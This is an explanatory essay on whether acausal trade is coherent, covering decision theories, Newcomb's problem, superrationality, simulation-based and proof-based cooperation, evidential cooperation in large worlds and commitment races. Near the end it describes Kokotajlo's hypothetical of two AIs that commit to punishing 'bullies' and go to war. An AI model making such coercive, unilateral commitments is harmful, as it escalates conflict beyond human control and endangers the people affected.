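# Is acausal trade coherent? The dispute among rationalist and effective altruist writers

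## What is acausal trade, and where did the idea come from?

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each helps the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. Joshua Fox (2012) described the idea in *Acausal trade*, an article on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Other members have edited the article since. It says that each agent benefits by working out what the other wants and doing it, perhaps without direct evidence that the other exists. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* page, written for the effective altruism movement, gives nearly the same definition but adds the word "speculative".

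The agents might live so far apart that light from one never reaches the other, or in different Everett branches, the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In every case, neither agent can build a reputation with the other, punish cheating or go to court, as parties to a bargain usually can.

Writers on the two forums disagree about whether such a deal makes sense at all, whether real agents with limited knowledge and predictive ability could ever make one, and whether any of this would change how advanced AI treats humanity. Someone who finds the idea coherent may still think that nobody will ever make such a deal.

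### A trade between two universes

Suppose Ada and Ben live in separate universes. Ada wants there to be sculptures, anywhere at all, and Ben wants there to be forests. Ada's universe happens to suit trees better than stone-carving, so by giving up 1 unit of what she values she can create 3 units of what Ben values. Ben is in the mirror-image position. Ada's results look like this, and Ben's are the same with the names swapped:

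| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada helps** | +2 | −1 |
| **Ada refuses** | +3 | 0 |

The example works only if Ada cares about sculptures she will never see. The LessWrong article treats such concern as ordinary, such as when people care about suffering in distant countries or about the long dead, whom nobody can help. An agent who wanted only to own sculptures would gain nothing from trading with Ben.

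Ada and Ben face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game-theory puzzle in which two players choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. In either column, Ada gets exactly 1 more if she refuses. The same is true for Ben. So both refuse and get 0, when they could each have had 2.

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing Ada does affects Ben, so the probability *r* that she gives to his helping is the same whether she helps or not. Helping is therefore worth 3*r* − 1 to her and refusing is worth 3*r*, which makes refusing better whatever the value of *r*.

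Helping can be Ada's better choice only if the probability that Ben helps varies with what she does. Let *p* be the chance that Ben helps given that Ada helps, and *q* the chance that he helps given that she refuses. Helping is then worth 3*p* − 1 and refusing is worth 3*q*, so helping is better whenever *p* − *q* is more than one third. This gap measures dependence, meaning how much the other agent's choice varies with one's own through prediction or similarity, without causal contact. The gap is 1 if Ben is certain to decide as Ada does, and 0 if his decision is unrelated to hers, in which case helping leaves her one unit worse off. Much of the dispute over acausal trade is about whether this gap is a legitimate reason to act, and how large it could be between real agents.

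### Newcomb's problem and what counts as "my choice"

Philosophers have argued about the legitimacy question since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and she has since left. Should the agent take both boxes, or only the opaque one?

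Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains. Yet with a predictor this good, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In the trade above, Ben's possible help corresponds to Ada's opaque box, and the unit she could keep for herself corresponds to the transparent one.

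The main decision theories part ways here because each has a different idea of what an agent is choosing.

A follower of CDT treats "my choice" as a physical act and considers only its effects. The boxes are already full or empty, so this agent takes both, and in Ada's place would refuse to help.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also concerns acts, but the agent picks the act that would be the best news, including news about events the act does not cause. Taking one box would be excellent news about what is in the opaque box. If Ada thinks that Ben reasons much as she does, her own helping would be good news about him. EDT runs into trouble in another imaginary case, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent following the standard form of EDT won't smoke, because smoking would be bad news, even though abstaining gives no protection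 against cancer. Philosophers have built refined versions of EDT that permit smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents following these versions take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By Lewis's equivalence, Ada would presumably lose her trade as well if she followed one of them.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt at a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still smokes in the smoking lesion problem. It belongs to a wider family called logical decision theory (LDT). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical procedure, and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever the procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but we would expect the same answer from both.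 The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind because the predictor models its reasoning, and it smokes because the lesion doesn't calculate anything. Ada helps if Ben runs the same procedure that she does, or if he has a good enough model of it and responds to what the model shows.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page defines the best policy as the one that looks best by the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. In a case known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicted that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, and agents following CDT or EDT ordinarily refuse. But before the toss,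 the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent pays.

That feature matters for trade because an agent may already know that it is in the worse position. Fox's article gives the example of two programs, one that values time and one that values space, either of which might run in a time-rich or a space-rich universe. Before either knows where it will run, each does best with a policy of serving the other's goal if it lands in the universe better suited to that goal, provided the other has the same policy. A UDT agent keeps to this policy even after it learns where it is running.

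None of these theories requires an agent to help in every case. An agent following any of them turns Ben down when *p* − *q* is zero. Decision theories widely agree on cooperation when the dependence is total. Treutlein (2023) observes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that EDT, FDT and even some variants of CDT prescribe cooperation between two programs with identical source code.

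Orthodox CDT still has many defenders. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that taking both boxes is rational even when both are transparent, while granting that most people who do so leave with $1,000 and nearly all those who "irrationally" take one box leave with a million. On this view, Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds to the act she predicts, not to how people decide on it. Pointing out that one-boxers end up richer is unlikely to settle the dispute, since both sides already agree that they do. They disagree about whether the benefit of being disposed to act in a certain way is a reason to act that way.

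### From superrationality to the wiki article

The idea that distant minds might cooperate just by thinking alike goes back at least to a June 1983 *Scientific American* column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He imagined a letter to twenty players who do not know one another's identities. Anyone who replies by telegram wins a billion dollars, so long as nobody else replies. If all twenty reason identically, nobody wins by always replying or by never replying. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. Somebody then wins a little over a third of the time, and each player's chance of winning is just under 2%.

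Hofstadter called players who reason this way "superrational". They assume the problem has one correct answer for everyone in their position, then ask which answer would be best for each of them if everyone gave it. Hofstadter denied that this involved any mysterious influence. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without either influencing the other.

Hofstadter also tried a Prisoner's Dilemma on twenty friends, each making a single move that counted against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several friends reasoned, as a CDT agent would, that their own move could not affect anyone else's. Even some of the cooperators had what Hofstadter considered the wrong reasons: one tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go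 on record as a defector. The experiment was small and informal, but it is some evidence against the view that clever people will converge on superrationality unprompted.

Hofstadter replied that superrational players must not only be clever but also count on one another to be superrational. This reliance is fragile. In a variant suggested by the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can press a button for a sure $100, or hold back and get $1,000 if nobody presses. If the others choose independently, pressing has the higher expected payoff once each of them is less than about 89% likely to hold back. A player who wavers slightly, and realises that the others are probably wavering too, has a reason to waver more. Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, only examples like these.

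The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe divided in two, with his exact double in the other half. If Leslie throws a stone, so does the double. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for getting things done.

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) gave a more general account of why an agent might act for the sake of something it cannot cause. Drescher illustrated it with a raised hand in the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. If the universe is deterministic, its state a billion years ago either had or lacked the property of leading, by the laws of physics, to Drescher's hand being up now. By raising the hand, Drescher can satisfy a whim that the past should have had this property, without changing the past. Drescher then applied the same reasoning to cooperation, adding that the person one helps need not be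 the person whose help one receives, as long as the two decisions have the same structure. Drescher acknowledged that the argument assumed an idealised symmetry between the players, that no formal theory supported it, and that it was an open question whether it applied to people of ordinary rationality.

Two LessWrong posts tried to supply the formal theory in August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had been mentioning an unpublished "timeless decision theory" for some time. Wei Dai gave up waiting for it and posted an alternative on 13 August, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers an agent that is a program and knows its own source code. When the agent picks an output, it also determines what happens in every other program that calls it as a subroutine or contains logically equivalent code. Dai treats a physical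 universe as one such program, so the agent's choice can matter in many universes at once, and the agent never formally rules out the ones its observations seem to exclude. This became updateless decision theory (UDT), though the name came later, as did the refinement of choosing a complete policy at once.

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky (2009) published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian one shows before light could have travelled between them. This link remains even if the observer knows the physical starting state of both machines, because the observer still hasn't worked out the answer. Yudkowsky proposed giving the answer its own node in a causal diagram, upstream of both displays, and having an agent choose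 as though it controlled the corresponding node for its own reasoning. This allowed Hofstadter's argument to be expressed in the standard mathematics of causal models. Yudkowsky's longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses the proposal to derive one-boxing and mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. FDT is a descendant of timeless decision theory.

Earlier arguments for cooperation relied mostly on the agents sharing the same reasoning, the same program, or at least the same problem. Fox's article drops that requirement. Ada and Ben can have different goals and different kinds of mind, and neither needs to be told that the other exists. Each has to judge how likely it is that a suitable partner exists, predict what that partner would do, and scale its help to the odds. The article adds that both must be good enough at prediction, and that the weaker must be able to offer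 enough to make the trade worthwhile for the stronger. It also addresses the objection that Ada could resolve to help and then back out at the last moment, replying that a competent predictor would have foreseen that too.

This claim is much bolder than Hofstadter's or Drescher's. In the earlier arguments, *p* − *q* was large because the agents were alike. Without that likeness, only prediction can make it large. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2009 post that his theory could not yet handle computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly, and Ada and Ben would have to be computations of this kind. When LessWrong's staff republished the article, crediting Fox with most of it, a commenter complained that it was "full of dubious assertions" and wrong in various details.

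Later writers have described three routes to a deal. In mutual prediction, each agent models the other and helps only if it predicts help in return. In correlation between similar reasoners, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what others who think like it will do, which is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In simulation-based trade, one party simulates the other and rewards the simulated agent for keeping its side of the deal. Treutlein reserves the term "acausal trade" for agents who simulate each other to reach an agreement and treats ECL as closely related, whereas the EA Forum files posts on ECL under acausal trade.

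## Can two agents who never interact make a deal at all?

The simplest objection to acausal trade is that Ben will do the same thing whatever Ada does. If he helps, Ada gets her 3 units whether or not she gives anything up, so she should keep her own unit. If he doesn't help, she should certainly keep it.

This objection is right unless Ben's choice varies with Ada's. In the trade described earlier, helping beats refusing only when 3(*p* − *q*) exceeds 1, so a high *p* is not enough. Suppose Ada is 95% sure Ben will help because she thinks forest-lovers are generous. If her refusal wouldn't lower that figure, *p* and *q* are both 95%, so *p* − *q* is zero and she should take the sculptures and give nothing.

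Suppose Ben helps exactly when he predicts that Ada will, and his predictions are right with probability *a* whatever she does. Then *p* is *a* and *q* is 1 − *a*, so the gap is more than one third, and Ada should help, if *a* is more than two thirds. Or suppose there is some chance that Ben decides exactly as Ada does, and otherwise his choice has nothing to do with hers. Then that chance is the gap, and it has to be more than one in three. A smaller gap is enough if each unit given provides a larger benefit. If 1 unit from Ada gave Ben 100, and vice versa, a gap of just over 1% would be enough.

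So the trade doesn't need perfect prediction, but something still has to produce the gap.

### Backing out at the last moment

Fox replies to the would-be cheat that a good predictor would foresee the cheating. In terms of these probabilities, if Ada plans to help and then backs out, she has refused, so the chance that Ben helps is *q*. Her earlier good intentions don't raise that chance, because Ben responds to what he thinks she will finally do.

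Distance also removes a temptation that ordinary traders face. A buyer who already has the goods may wonder why she should still pay. Ada never sees Ben's sculptures, so she never reaches a point where she knows he has done his part but she hasn't done hers.

A follower of CDT can accept all of this and still refuse to trade, because Ada can't change Ben's prediction, however good it is. Fox's reply ensures that the calculation accounts for cheating, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Ada should use a different calculation.

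In some cases, cheating does benefit the cheater. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, described one in a list of open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). Most agents in a population follow UDT or its relatives, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. When random pairs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the CDT agents do better.

Consider a population of three with Ada's payoffs, in which two agents reason alike and the third uses CDT. Each of the two has an even chance of meeting the other, so the gap is one half, and both help, averaging half a unit each. The CDT agent always meets a helper and gets 3. If it converted, all three would help and get 2, so it has no reason to convert. A commenter replied that this is the usual advantage of having people think you are correlated with them when you know you aren't, like being able to cheat undetected.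 That seems a fair description, but it doesn't explain how the alternative is an improvement if CDT agents can consider it and reasonably decline it, which is Dai's puzzle.

### Trades with a causal link left in

Defenders sometimes try to make acausal trade look ordinary by starting with familiar transactions and gradually removing the contact between the parties. In one example from 2026, a student of history learns that a vanished civilisation cared a lot about having apples in particular places and gave to charity in return for them. She thinks its descendants probably survive somewhere and would send $50 to a charity she likes if she put an apple in the right spot. She can't negotiate with them or check that they paid, but placing the apple may still be a good bet.

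A commenter pointed out that this example is so easy to accept because the descendants will look at the spot, so the apple causes the donation. The student can't open the negotiation or verify the result, but she can reason in the everyday way about what happens if she does or doesn't place the apple.

Now suppose that nobody ever looks. A donor somewhere gives because he *thinks* that someone like her would put an apple there. Why should she bother? If he is going to donate, he'll donate without the apple. The commenter answered that the donor's opinion of her has to depend somehow on what she really does, and said that this is the controversial part. The commenter had no objection to trades with a link in one direction, but remained unsure about trades with no link in either direction.

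The example's author had already answered that a correlation between our acts, so that you act if I do and don't if I don't, is enough for a trade, whether or not anyone calls it causal. But this assumes that you are much more likely to act if I do than if I don't. In the apple story, ordinary causation makes that true, but no such causation connects Ada and Ben.

*Acausal Trade*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes trading with an exact copy of oneself in the next room, whom one will meet after both have chosen, from trading with a copy in the next universe, whom one will never meet. Its author had a simple way to break acausal trades, but it worked only when the copy was in the next universe.

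### Simulating someone who is simulating you

The most obvious way for Ben's choice to depend on Ada's is for him to simulate her. In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander built a theology on this idea in an April Fools' Day post called *The Hour I First Believed*. It starts with two prisoners in separate rooms, each with a computer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. One prisoner thinks of an offer. The other reads it in the simulation and thinks of an answer, which the first can read in turn. The same negotiation takes place in each room, and no message leaves either one. Alexander then replaces the prisoners with superintelligent AIs that each control a universe and bargain their way to one shared set of values.

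But suppose Ben plans to simulate Ada and help if the simulated Ada helps, and Ada plans to do the same with Ben. To find out what Ada does, Ben's computer has to simulate her simulating him, which includes his simulation of her, and so on without end. Each simulation needs a result from the one inside it, so neither computer ever produces an answer, however fast it is.

Ben could stop the regress by assuming an answer at some depth. But if every level copies the one beneath it, they will all give the answer he assumed, whether that is to help or to refuse. He could instead check whether Ada's program is identical to his own and help only if it is. That check is quick, but he would then refuse to help a partner who reasons just as he does but whose code differs by a comma.

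In *Universes Out of Sync*, Curtis Heinen (2022) went further and argued that Alexander's kind of trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Heinen holds that a perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe, and that real universes can't communicate. The AI running a perfect simulation therefore can't communicate with it, which means the AI can't observe the simulation, and it can't trade without observing it.

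This half of the argument doesn't seem to work. Alexander's universes can't communicate because nothing physically connects them, whereas a simulation runs on a computer that its owner can read, even if it is exactly like something out of reach. Heinen makes a better, related point that watching the simulation changes the watcher. The AI then takes a different path than it otherwise would have, so a correct simulation of that AI has to include the watching, which brings back the regress.

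Heinen argued against imperfect simulations because their small errors would grow over time and nobody could detect them without seeing the other universe. A simpler AI would also fall behind when it simulated a more complex one. The traders would therefore need to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they couldn't do that without already being able to trade.

That is a serious difficulty for Alexander, whose AIs are supposed to follow entire universes in step, but a much smaller one for Ada and Ben. Ben has to predict only one decision, and on the terms above he only has to be right more than two thirds of the time. He also doesn't have to keep pace with Ada, since the two universes share no clock. But Heinen's point about undetectable errors still applies. Ben can never compare a prediction with the real Ada, so he needs some other basis for confidence in his accuracy.

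### Proofs instead of simulations

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks agents should reason about each other's programs instead of simulating them. An agent can often work out what a program will do without running it. This reasoning can finish even when the other agent is also considering arguments, whereas nested simulations would never end.

Critch's example uses Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, which Critch explained in words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Suppose Ada and Ben are programs that can read each other's code. Let *x* be the statement "both programs help", and let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Critch calls the pair trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that if there is a proof that both will help, they will. Each program is written to help if it can prove that the pair is trustworthy. The lemma shows that both programs help.

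1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If both help, then the pair is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If there is a proof that both help, there is a proof that the pair is trustworthy, since step 1 turns one proof into the other.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. If there is a proof that the pair is trustworthy, both help. This is the rule that the two programs follow.
4. □*x* → *x*. Steps 2 and 3 together lead from a proof that both help to both helping. So the pair is trustworthy.
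5. □(□*x* → *x*). Steps 1 to 4 are a proof that the pair is trustworthy, so such a proof exists.
6. *x*. By steps 3 and 5, both programs help.

Neither program has run the other, and the argument is six lines long. A more obvious rule, "help if you can prove that both of us help", also leads to cooperation, but showing this takes a harder result, Löb's theorem. GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page presents the lemma as a simpler alternative to Löb's theorem.

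A cheat can't exploit the rule either. Suppose Ben's program always refuses. Ada can prove that *x* is false, so proving □*x* → *x* would amount to proving that her own proof system never contradicts itself. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Ada's search therefore fails, and she refuses too.

The gap between these programs is as large as it could be, since Ada helps if Ben's program follows the rule and refuses if his always refuses. So two programs' choices can coherently depend on each other in the right way without either simulating the other. This answers the regress objection but not the follower of CDT, who will point out that the comparison is between two different programs, and that a program already running can't choose to have been another one.

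One critic of Critch's proposal thought the result did not extend very far beyond the example. Searching for proofs is intractable in general, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and nobody knew a natural way to extend the argument much beyond simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The critic still expected some other mathematics to justify this kind of cooperation.

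The programs in the example also have certainty, whereas a real agent working out what a distant stranger would do has to deal in probabilities. GreaterWrong describes a probabilistic version of the lemma as a way for agents to cooperate under uncertainty "if it works out". Abram Demski proved such a version in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), but had not yet confirmed that its assumptions were reasonable. Even a fully satisfactory version would assume some knowledge of the other agent's reasoning. The two programs get that knowledge by reading each other's code, but Ada has no copy of Ben's.

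### Is a gap without a cause a reason to act?

Even if Ada somehow had good grounds for believing in a large gap, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, would say she should refuse. Schwarz considers a prisoner and her clone. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both confess, they get five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Schwarz thinks that confessing is rational, even against a clone, and that two rational clones will therefore serve five years each.

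Schwarz's other cases make FDT look stranger. In one, a person can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the person is already being blackmailed. In another, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. So under FDT, he should have children and be miserable, even though he already exists.

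These two cases differ from Ada's because the blackmail victim knows that the blackmailer has struck and the son knows that he was born, while Ada doesn't know what Ben has done. An EDT agent would pay the $1 and stay childless, because neither act is bad news about anything still in doubt, but the same agent could still help Ben. So someone can consistently find FDT's advice absurd in those two cases and accept acausal trade. Only the clone case applies directly to Ada. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the blackmail case from neutral premises, and the clone case seems no easier to settle.

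Schwarz also makes the technical objection that an FDT agent, to compare its options, has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it recommends two implies that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. Dai's list of open problems includes much the same question, so people working on these theories share the worry. EDT avoids the problem because it treats *p* and *q* as ordinary conditional probabilities, but it has the trouble with smoking lesions instead.

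If the aim is to build agents who cooperate, Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agents want. If Ada valued Ben's forests as highly as her own sculptures, she would give up 1 unit to create 3, with no need for predictions or gaps. She would do so even if Ben gave her nothing, so this is generosity rather than trade.

A selfish CDT agent would see the advantage of rewriting itself to be cooperative before anyone had made a prediction about it. But a commenter on *Can you control the past*, an essay on this kind of influence without causation, noted that the rewritten agent would still ignore correlations that existed before the rewrite. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box only if the predictor had studied it after the rewrite. Ben's prediction doesn't come from observing Ada, so the rewritten agent would presumably still refuse to cooperate with him.

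### Doubts among the theory's supporters

In his 2023 post, Dai listed puzzles about UDT and wrote that he was no longer sure it was "even on the right track". One of the problems bears on trade between people. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and can treat the link between its decision and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have no such code to consult, so it is unclear how they could work out what their choices imply about anyone else's.

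Another researcher replied in the comments that work on learning theory had since made progress on several of the problems and had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, though not for any of the early attempts to formalise it. Dai was not persuaded, and said that philosophical approaches that look close to success tend to run into new problems.

A year later, under David Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a commenter who appears to be Dai wrote that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. He still thought it better than any other specific theory he knew, but thought someone might replace it. He was more strongly opposed to building it into AIs, which might then never abandon it.

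The same doubts came up in 2026, when Tom Davidson posted a short dialogue called *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. A commenter, apparently Dai again, objected that the title was too confident. The commenter wrote that nobody has a formal decision theory without serious flaws from which to derive acausal trade, so we can't be very sure that it is "even a thing".

Davidson replied that people can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. On a first pass, both EDT and UDT support acausal trade. Simulation-based trade can work even under CDT, since an agent who may be inside a simulation can earn a reward through its actions there. Trade requires only that some powerful agents follow one of these theories.

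The two were partly answering different questions, since the commenter wanted to know whether trade follows from correct reasoning and Davidson wanted to know whether it is likely to happen. If enough agents follow EDT and think alike, they will help one another even if EDT is mistaken, just as people can trade because of a false belief. Davidson's prediction therefore depends less on solving decision theory than the commenter's objection implies. But this gives Ada no reason to join in unless she already thinks the gap is worth acting on.

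The commenter also doubted that agreement among several theories settles much. For the first half-century of decision theory, nobody thought that updatelessness might be worth investigating, and theories still undiscovered could support different conclusions. The commenter would not defer to people who had thought about acausal trade for a long time either, since humans are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas. The commenter added that even if acausal trade is sound in principle, whoever is simulating us might follow a decision theory that rules it out, might want nothing we can offer, or might find that arranging the trade takes too many resources.

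## Could real agents find partners and agree on terms?

So far, Ada has known that Ben exists, but a real agent in her position wouldn't know this. Let *e* be the probability that a suitable partner exists, meaning someone who wants what Ada can make, can make what she wants, and might respond to her choice. If Ada helps, she gives up her 1 unit whether or not such a partner exists. Helping is therefore worth 3*ep* − 1 and refusing is worth 3*eq*, so she should help only if 3*e*(*p* − *q*) is more than 1.

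If Ada thinks there is an even chance that a partner exists, the gap now has to be more than two thirds. If she thinks the chance is below one in three, even perfect dependence won't make the trade worthwhile at this rate of exchange.

### Too many possible partners

Critics think that *e* is tiny for any partner one could name. A commenter on the apple example guessed that at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of possible civilisations care about apples in particular spots. At those odds, a gift of 1 unit would have to bring back 10¹⁰⁰ units to break even. The commenter also thought that even a superintelligence couldn't model so many possible agents well enough to predict their decisions, and that half the civilisations with views about apples might want that spot kept clear.

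Another commenter compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, and some may punish belief in the others. Suppose Ada thinks that Ben, who rewards forests, is exactly as likely to exist as Cara, who rewards bare ground. If their rewards are equal and depend on her choice to the same degree, planting a forest brings her no net expected reward, and she loses the money she spent on the trees.

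Fox says it is enough to know, with some probability, that the other agent is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources. The critics object that nobody knows the utility function.

One reply is to begin with a small group that everyone would think of. A commenter, apparently Matolcsi, suggested that the first deals should be between whoever wins the race to build advanced AI in each of the Everett branches that have split off since ChatGPT's release. That starting date is meant to be a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on without talking because it stands out. These winners could then look for partners in branches that split off earlier, and later among stranger minds. The commenter expected each step to be harder than the last, and did not know how to please beings in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. Even the first step is disputable, since Soares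 doubts that people could work out which AI goals to put resources toward.

Another commenter described a case in which the partners already know of one another. Several factions on Earth can't agree on what to do with space, so they divide it up and send out probes, each run by an agent with its own faction's values. The probes travel so far that the expansion of the universe cuts off contact between them. Each agent still receives old light from the others' regions and builds computers large enough to simulate the other agents. Two of them conclude that both would do better if they swapped places. Each then does what the other's faction wants, provided its simulations show that the other will do the same.

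In this story, *e* is close to 1, because every agent knows who else was launched and what they wanted. The agents know this from a shared past, which Ada and Ben don't have. The commenter admitted that the set-up was biased toward trade and offered it only as a case in which refusing to consider acausal trade would be foolish. The commenter also thought that limits on simulation might well rule out trade between universes.

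### Cooperating with a whole population

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require agents to find a particular partner. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) begins with a variant of Hofstadter's Prisoner's Dilemma for twenty friends, in which the players know that they think alike. Each can give $2 to each of the other nineteen or take $5, so they get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all take. Oesterheld would give, since that makes it more likely that the others will too.

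This seldom matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. But a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason about such problems as we do but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can produce 1 more unit of what she values, or 100 units of what distant agents value, perhaps by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Elsewhere, an art lover's world is already full of interesting things but also has wars and blood sports, which she could easily reduce. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help the other is evidence that the other will do the same.

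The agents need only a rough idea of which values are common among agents who reason this way, and neither has to identify the other. Oesterheld suggests looking to evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution for clues about those values. The rival gods also become less of a problem, because when two equally common values are directly opposed, an agent can leave both alone and promote something that many agents want.

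Oesterheld gives an example calculation. Suppose *n* agents are certain to choose alike. Each can create *u* units for its own values, or *b* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If they all help, each of the *n* helpers has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given agent, so each agent can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb* units. If they all refuse, each gets *u*. Each should therefore help whenever *kb* is greater than *u*. Even if each agent can help only one other, it should do so when the recipient gains slightly more than the helper gives up. An agent who accepts this reasoning gives its own values no priority over anyone else's.

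Oesterheld calls the calculation's assumptions unrealistic, since most real correlations would be weak, but he thinks the number of agents makes up for this. Suppose 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with Ada, but each of the remaining billion is one percentage point more likely to help if she does. By helping, she can expect 10 million more agents to help.

But those helpers also have more agents to choose from. The number *n* dropped out of the calculation, and it still does when the correlation is weak. With a gap of 1%, Ada's choice to help is worth about 0.01*kb* to her, so if each agent helps one other, who gains 100 times what the helper gives up, she only breaks even. Large numbers do make up for weak correlations if *k* is large as well, as it would be if a single act pleased everyone anywhere who cares about art. Then a very small gap can be enough, provided that each beneficiary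 still gains more than Ada gives up.

Oesterheld denies that this is another Pascal's wager, because many small, nearly independent chances of cooperation add up to a likely benefit. In the same way, a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, almost certainly contains plenty of blue ones. This seems right for nearly independent chances, but a large number of agents doesn't reduce doubts that apply to all of them at once, such as whether the universe is large enough or whether this kind of correlation exists.

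If Ada is correlated only with near-copies of herself, she would have little to trade with them, because they would mostly share her values. Oesterheld replies that very different minds can use the same decision theory. Two agents can both follow EDT while wanting different things and estimating probabilities differently.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Agents who consult the same theory can still differ in how they model a problem, which evidence they notice, and how they approximate calculations too large to do exactly. The post makes this point about bargaining, but it applies to ECL too. Oesterheld himself says that acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason. Ada's choice is therefore evidence only about agents who have thought about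 this kind of cooperation and find similar considerations persuasive, and nobody knows how many of them want something other than sculptures.

Some agents could also tend to do the opposite of what Ada does, so that they are less likely to help if she does. Oesterheld doubts that there are many. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had helped, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. Three or more agents also can't all be opposites of one another, because if Ada always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Cara, then Ada and Cara always do the same thing.

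### Who swerves?

Even willing partners have to settle how much each gives. Oesterheld describes three players who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake, have different tastes, and must each send cake to the others before any arrives. Many exchanges would leave all three better off, but each player would prefer a different one. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that each gains equally. This works if they all arrive at the same weights.

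An agent might instead try to force the others to accept its terms. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. With some made-up numbers, Ada's results are:

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada swerves** | 0 | −1 |
| **Ada drives on** | +1 | −10 |

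If Ada throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben sees it, his best move is to swerve. So each has a reason to throw the wheel out first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo worries about agents who look only at the expected consequences of their acts. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Between distant agents, Ada moves "first" if she commits herself before she works out what Ben has committed to, regardless of who acts earlier in time. Once she has worked it out, she will adapt to him, so she is under pressure to commit before she has thought much about it. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each counts the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

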